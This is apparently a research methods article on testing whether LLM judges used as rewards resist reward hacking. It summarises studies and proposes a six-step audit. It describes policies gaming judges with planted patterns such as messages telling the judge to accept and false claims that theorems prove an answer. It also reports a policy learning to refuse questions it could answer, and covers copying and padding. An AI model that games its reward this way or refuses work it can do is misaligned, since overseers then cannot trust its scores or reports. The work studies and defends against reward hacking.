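A judge has become harder to game if the gap between its score and the hidden check's score grows less under the same optimization pressure. If J is the judge's pass rate and H is the hidden check's, then:

growth of the gap = (J after − J before) − (H after − H before)

The table applies this to three judges, using illustrative numbers.

| Judge | Judge's pass rate | Hidden check's pass rate | Growth of the gap |
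|---|---|---|---|
| Without the article | 60% → 90% | 50% → 52% | 28 points |
| With the article | 55% → 70% | 50% → 61% | 4 points |
| With the article, very strict | 5% → 6% | 50% → 50% | 1 point |

The strict judge has the smallest growth only because it rejects nearly everything, so the policy learns nothing. The result therefore has to include the hidden check's score.

Researchers can measure optimization pressure by N in best-of-N selection, and by the number of steps or the KL divergence from the starting policy in training. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the usual plot of both scores against KL divergence, where the gap between the curves is treated as the degree of overoptimization. It is best to report steps as well, because the two measures can disagree. In Wang's first math experiments, the apparent effect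 of policy size depended on which measure was used.

Comparing average scores can miss disagreements among the highest-scoring outputs. These disagreements have a larger effect on training, according to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), so someone should also read the outputs the judge scores highest.

### The controlled comparison

The cleanest experiment is to train the same starting policy against the same judge model under two conditions. The judge's prompt includes the source material in one condition but not in the other. The policy gets the source in both. The rest of the judge's prompt, the training data, the algorithm and the number of steps stay the same.

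Each condition needs several runs with different random seeds. In *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained agents to operate computers, test success had a standard deviation of about 2 points across repeated runs, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. Variation can be much larger for particular kinds of input. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026), a model learned to refuse a group of questions it had previously answered correctly, and the share it refused ranged from 10% to 68% across five runs with the same judge and settings.

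The hidden check has to measure coverage as well as support, or copying and very short summaries will look like improvements. For summaries, reviewers could write questions about what a reader needs from each article before they see any outputs. They would then check whether each summary answers the questions correctly and whether the article supports the summary's claims. The check shouldn't reuse the judge's criteria, because doing so can change the result. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel preferred the trained policy when it used the training rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy without them.

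If accuracy doesn't improve under the judges, a third condition that uses the correct answers as the reward helps explain why. When Wang trained a 1.5B policy this way, accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges were probably the reason it stayed flat in the other conditions. A 0.5B policy gained only 2.2 points, too little to distinguish from no gain, so its flat accuracy under the judges is only weak evidence about them.

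The judge and the hidden check also need to score the same outputs. After 50 training steps against a 3B judge, the accuracy of the 1.5B policy's random samples had risen by 23 points. The accuracy of its greedy answers, which always use the most likely next token, had risen by only 3.5 points, within the margin of error. Training had mostly made the policy produce the answers that were already most likely more often. Comparing the judge's score on one kind of output with the hidden check's score on the other would therefore show a false gap between the judge and the check.

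### What else could explain a smaller gap

Developers often change several things when they add source material, and any of them could make the judge look more robust.

For example, if only the runs with source material have a length penalty, the penalty could account for the whole benefit. The captions in Factually Augmented RLHF posed the same problem. When *SERL* (2025) removed the length control from a summarizer's training, average length passed 1,000 tokens within a few iterations.

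A stronger judge can have a similar effect without source material. Late in training, Wang's largest Qwen judge accepted far fewer wrong answers than the smaller ones did.

The wording of the prompt also affects how much reference answers seem to help. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) measured how often 11 judge models agreed with human preferences. Agreement averaged 73.7% with the paper's own prompt and no reference answer, 74.0% with an earlier prompt that included reference answers, and 79.1% with reference answers and more explicit instructions. Depending on the prompt, references seem to add either 0.3 or 5.4 percentage points.

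Source material may make the judge stricter without making it harder to game. Developers can test for this by raising the threshold of the judge without the source until both versions accept the same share of the starting policy's outputs.

### How close existing studies come

Yue and Vance's experiment comes closest to this design. They trained two models to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. The judge was Qwen3.5-9B, and in one condition its prompt included an extra line with the reference answer.

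The table shows results on new questions. The stricter threshold made the judge accept as many of the starting policy's answers as an answer key would. The last column is the share of capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire, that each policy knew before training and refused to give afterward.

| Judge | Qwen policy, right / wrong | Llama policy, right / wrong | Known capitals refused, Qwen / Llama |
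|---|---|---|---|
| No reference, default threshold | 62% / 31% | 81% / 18% | 0% / 0% |
| No reference, stricter threshold | 49% / 9% | 68% / 6% | 15% / 42% |
| With the reference answer | 52% / 7% | 80% / 9% | 0% / 0% |

The reference cut the Qwen policy's wrong answers from 31% to 7%, but a stricter threshold alone cut them to 9%. The reference's advantage is clearer in how many right answers the policies kept. With the stricter threshold, the Llama policy gave far fewer right answers and stopped naming many capitals it knew. The judge had rejected several correct answers about former states during training, and the policy learned to avoid the whole category. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the policy could still name nearly all of these capitals.

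This experiment controlled for the judge model, the policy, the data and the training budget. But the extra line contained a reference answer, not source material, and the answers were only a few words long, too short to measure coverage or copying from a document. The experiment also had only a few runs per condition.

Yan and colleagues tested the UniTE metric with and without the source text, but it had a human reference translation in both conditions, so the result shows only what the source adds when a reference is available.

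Two other studies compare training with and without reference answers. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, models judged their own outputs and trained on the verdicts. With references, a Llama model's score on AlpacaEval rose from 67.5 to 73.1, and a Qwen model's rose from 65.1 to 70.0. The two judge prompts also differed in wording. AlpacaEval uses a language model as its judge, so the higher scores could include some hacking.

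*Echo-N1* (2025) trained a model for empathetic conversation. Reward hacking began after about 3,000 samples without a reference response and about 4,000 with one. The reference may not account for the whole delay, because the reward also changed from a raw score to the probability that a reader would prefer the output to the reference.

*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) uses real source passages but shows them only to the judge. The policy answers from the question alone, so the setup can't test for copying from the source, one of the main exploits in summarization.

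None of these studies uses the full design, and no other published experiment appears to. The claim that source material makes a judge harder to game therefore still lacks its most direct test.

### Predicting the first exploit

A judge may have many flaws that a policy never finds. Lyu and colleagues predict which one a policy will exploit first from its exposure:

exposure = how often the policy produces the pattern × the judge's false-positive rate on it

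The expected number of undeserved rewards per training step is exposure multiplied by the number of outputs per step. A flaw that the judge always accepts has no effect if the policy never produces it.

The researchers trained a 1.5B Qwen policy on math problems with seven judges, all of which saw the reference answer. They studied 14 patterns that contain no real answer, including a lone opening bracket, "Thought process:" and messages telling the judge to accept. To measure false-positive rates, they submitted an example of each pattern as the answer to 471 problems.

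On its own, the policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 outputs, too few for any pattern to become common in a short run. The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three versions of the policy so that every pattern appeared at every level.

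Of the 36 main runs, 24 tested four judges and were split between hard and easy problems, nine tested the other three judges on hard problems, and three were controls without planted patterns. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited if the share of outputs that used it, were wrong and still passed the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points and stayed there at the next evaluation.

In all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the pattern with the highest exposure came first, while the one with the highest false-positive rate came first in only 6. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not help predict exploitation. One judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, with 93.3% accuracy, was exploited in one.

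The following pair comes from a later run in which the researchers planted only two patterns. The policy produced 256 outputs per step.

| Pattern | Share of outputs | False-positive rate | Expected undeserved rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that "advanced algorithms" show the answer is correct | 2.13% | 61% | 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3 |
| Claims that theorems prove the answer, without giving a proof | 0.59% | 90% | 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.4 |

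Although the claim about theorems had the higher false-positive rate, the policy exploited the claim about algorithms first, at step 60. In a repeat run, the policy again started with the claim about algorithms, but use of the claim about theorems rose sharply 20 steps later and had replaced it by the end. Exposure at the start predicts only the first exploit, because once that exploit is common, a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can overtake it, provided the policy still produces that pattern.

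Blocking that exploit may not help much either. In two runs, the researchers made the reward reject the pattern that had won before. Another pattern took over, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts before the fine-tuning. GRPO compares the outputs within a group, so an accepted output counts for more when the judge rejects most of the others. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share q, each accepted output gets an advantage of:

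√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

This is 1.9 when q is 0.2, typical of the hard problems, and 0.7 when q is 0.64, typical of the easy ones. The hard and easy problems also drew on two datasets in different proportions, so difficulty may not be the only reason for the result.

Planting the patterns let the researchers vary how often the policy produced them without changing the judge. But in the main runs, the planted patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, which is far from normal training. Six later runs with only two patterns, making up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, gave the same result: how often the policy produced each pattern determined which one it exploited first every time. The experiment doesn't show how often such patterns would appear naturally, or whether a larger policy would find exploits that aren't on the list.

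### Copying, padding and refusing

When a judge sees the source, the most likely exploits may be things the policy already does. Language models copy, pad and refuse without being deliberately trained to, so these behaviors could be rewarded often even if the judge wrongly accepts only a small share of them.

Pham and colleagues' starting policy, for example, refused 6.1% of questions. If all those refusals were unwarranted and a judge accepted 10% of them, a batch of 256 outputs would contain about 1.6 undeserved rewards. A strange string that appeared about once in 9,200 outputs, as Lyu and colleagues' natural patterns did, would add only about 0.025 undeserved rewards per batch, even with a false-positive rate of 90%.

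This is an inference from experiments on other exploits, and high exposure alone isn't enough. Under GRPO, a behavior becomes more common only if the judge rewards it more than the policy's average output. In one of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the judge accepted a pattern 30% of the time, but the pattern didn't become more common because the judge also accepted 26% of everything else. A refusal with a 10% chance of passing would normally earn less reward than a real attempt, except on questions where real attempts almost always fail. Copying is more worrying, because copied sentences in Pham and colleagues' data were supported more often than sentences the policy wrote itself.

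For these behaviors, the hidden check needs a definition of what counts as a false positive, since a copied article is fully supported by the source but isn't a summary.

Yue and Vance's results suggest that habits such as copying the opening of an article would also spread to new inputs. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer to one question, the policy mostly memorized it for that question, but when the reward favored long answers, the policy gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Copying an article's opening is more like writing at length than like memorizing one wrong answer, since it works on any article.

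### An audit in six steps

This audit starts with the tests that require the fewest resources. Developers should run each step both with and without giving the judge the source, wherever the comparison makes sense.

1. Swap the sources. Score the same outputs with their own source, with an unrelated one, and with their own source after changing a detail the output relies on. The unrelated source should lower the score sharply, and the changed detail should lower it clearly. If neither does, the judge isn't using the material and the remaining steps can wait.

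2. Submit strings with no content, such as a blank space, "Thought process:", "the document discusses" and a stock refusal, on several hundred sources that do contain the answer. If the judge accepts a string in none of n trials, the true rate is probably below 3/n, or 0.6% for 471 trials. Recent models still need this test. In Lyu and colleagues' audit, Qwen3.6-35B accepted a lone opening bracket on 84.7% of problems, whereas Qwen3.8-27B accepted no string on more than 1.5%.

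3. Submit the source itself. For a summary, this means the whole article and then only its opening sentences. For a translation it means the original sentence, and for an edit the unchanged image. If any of these scores higher than a good output, the judge needs a coverage requirement or another check on whether the output does the task.

4. Pad outputs with true claims. Take outputs with a known error or omission and add supported sentences that don't help the user. The score shouldn't rise, as it did under the reward that Amatya and colleagues examined. Then sample a few thousand outputs from the starting policy, count how often it copies, pads and refuses, and multiply each rate by the judge's false-positive rate on that behavior. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 samples, enough to conclude that a pattern missing from all of them occurs in fewer than 0.075% of outputs.

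5. Use best-of-N selection. Generate 64 outputs per source and let each version of the judge choose from the first 4, the first 16 and all 64. Both versions face the same candidates, so the pressure is equal. Then score the chosen outputs with the hidden check. Overoptimization appears under best-of-N selection as well as in reinforcement learning, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so a widening gap here is a good reason not to start training. A narrow gap is less informative, because a pattern that occurs once in 9,200 outputs has less than a 1% chance of being among the 64.

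6. Do a short training run with several seeds, and apply the hidden check every 10 steps or so. Problems can appear quickly. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), which trained a model on legal questions, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 while the reward rose. But 50 steps may be too few. In Wang's experiments, the judge's false-positive rate took between 19 and about 190 steps, depending on the pairing, to move halfway from its starting value to 100%.

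If the hidden check takes too much compute to run that often, a signal that takes less may help decide when to run it. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write responses with the rubric in view, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those responses fell without the rubric. This difference stopped shrinking at about the point where their panel's scores peaked, although the training judge's scores kept rising. They tested the signal only with rubrics, so it would need a separate trial with source documents. Passing a 200-step run doesn't show that a judge will hold up under longer training, so the hidden check should continue through the full training run.
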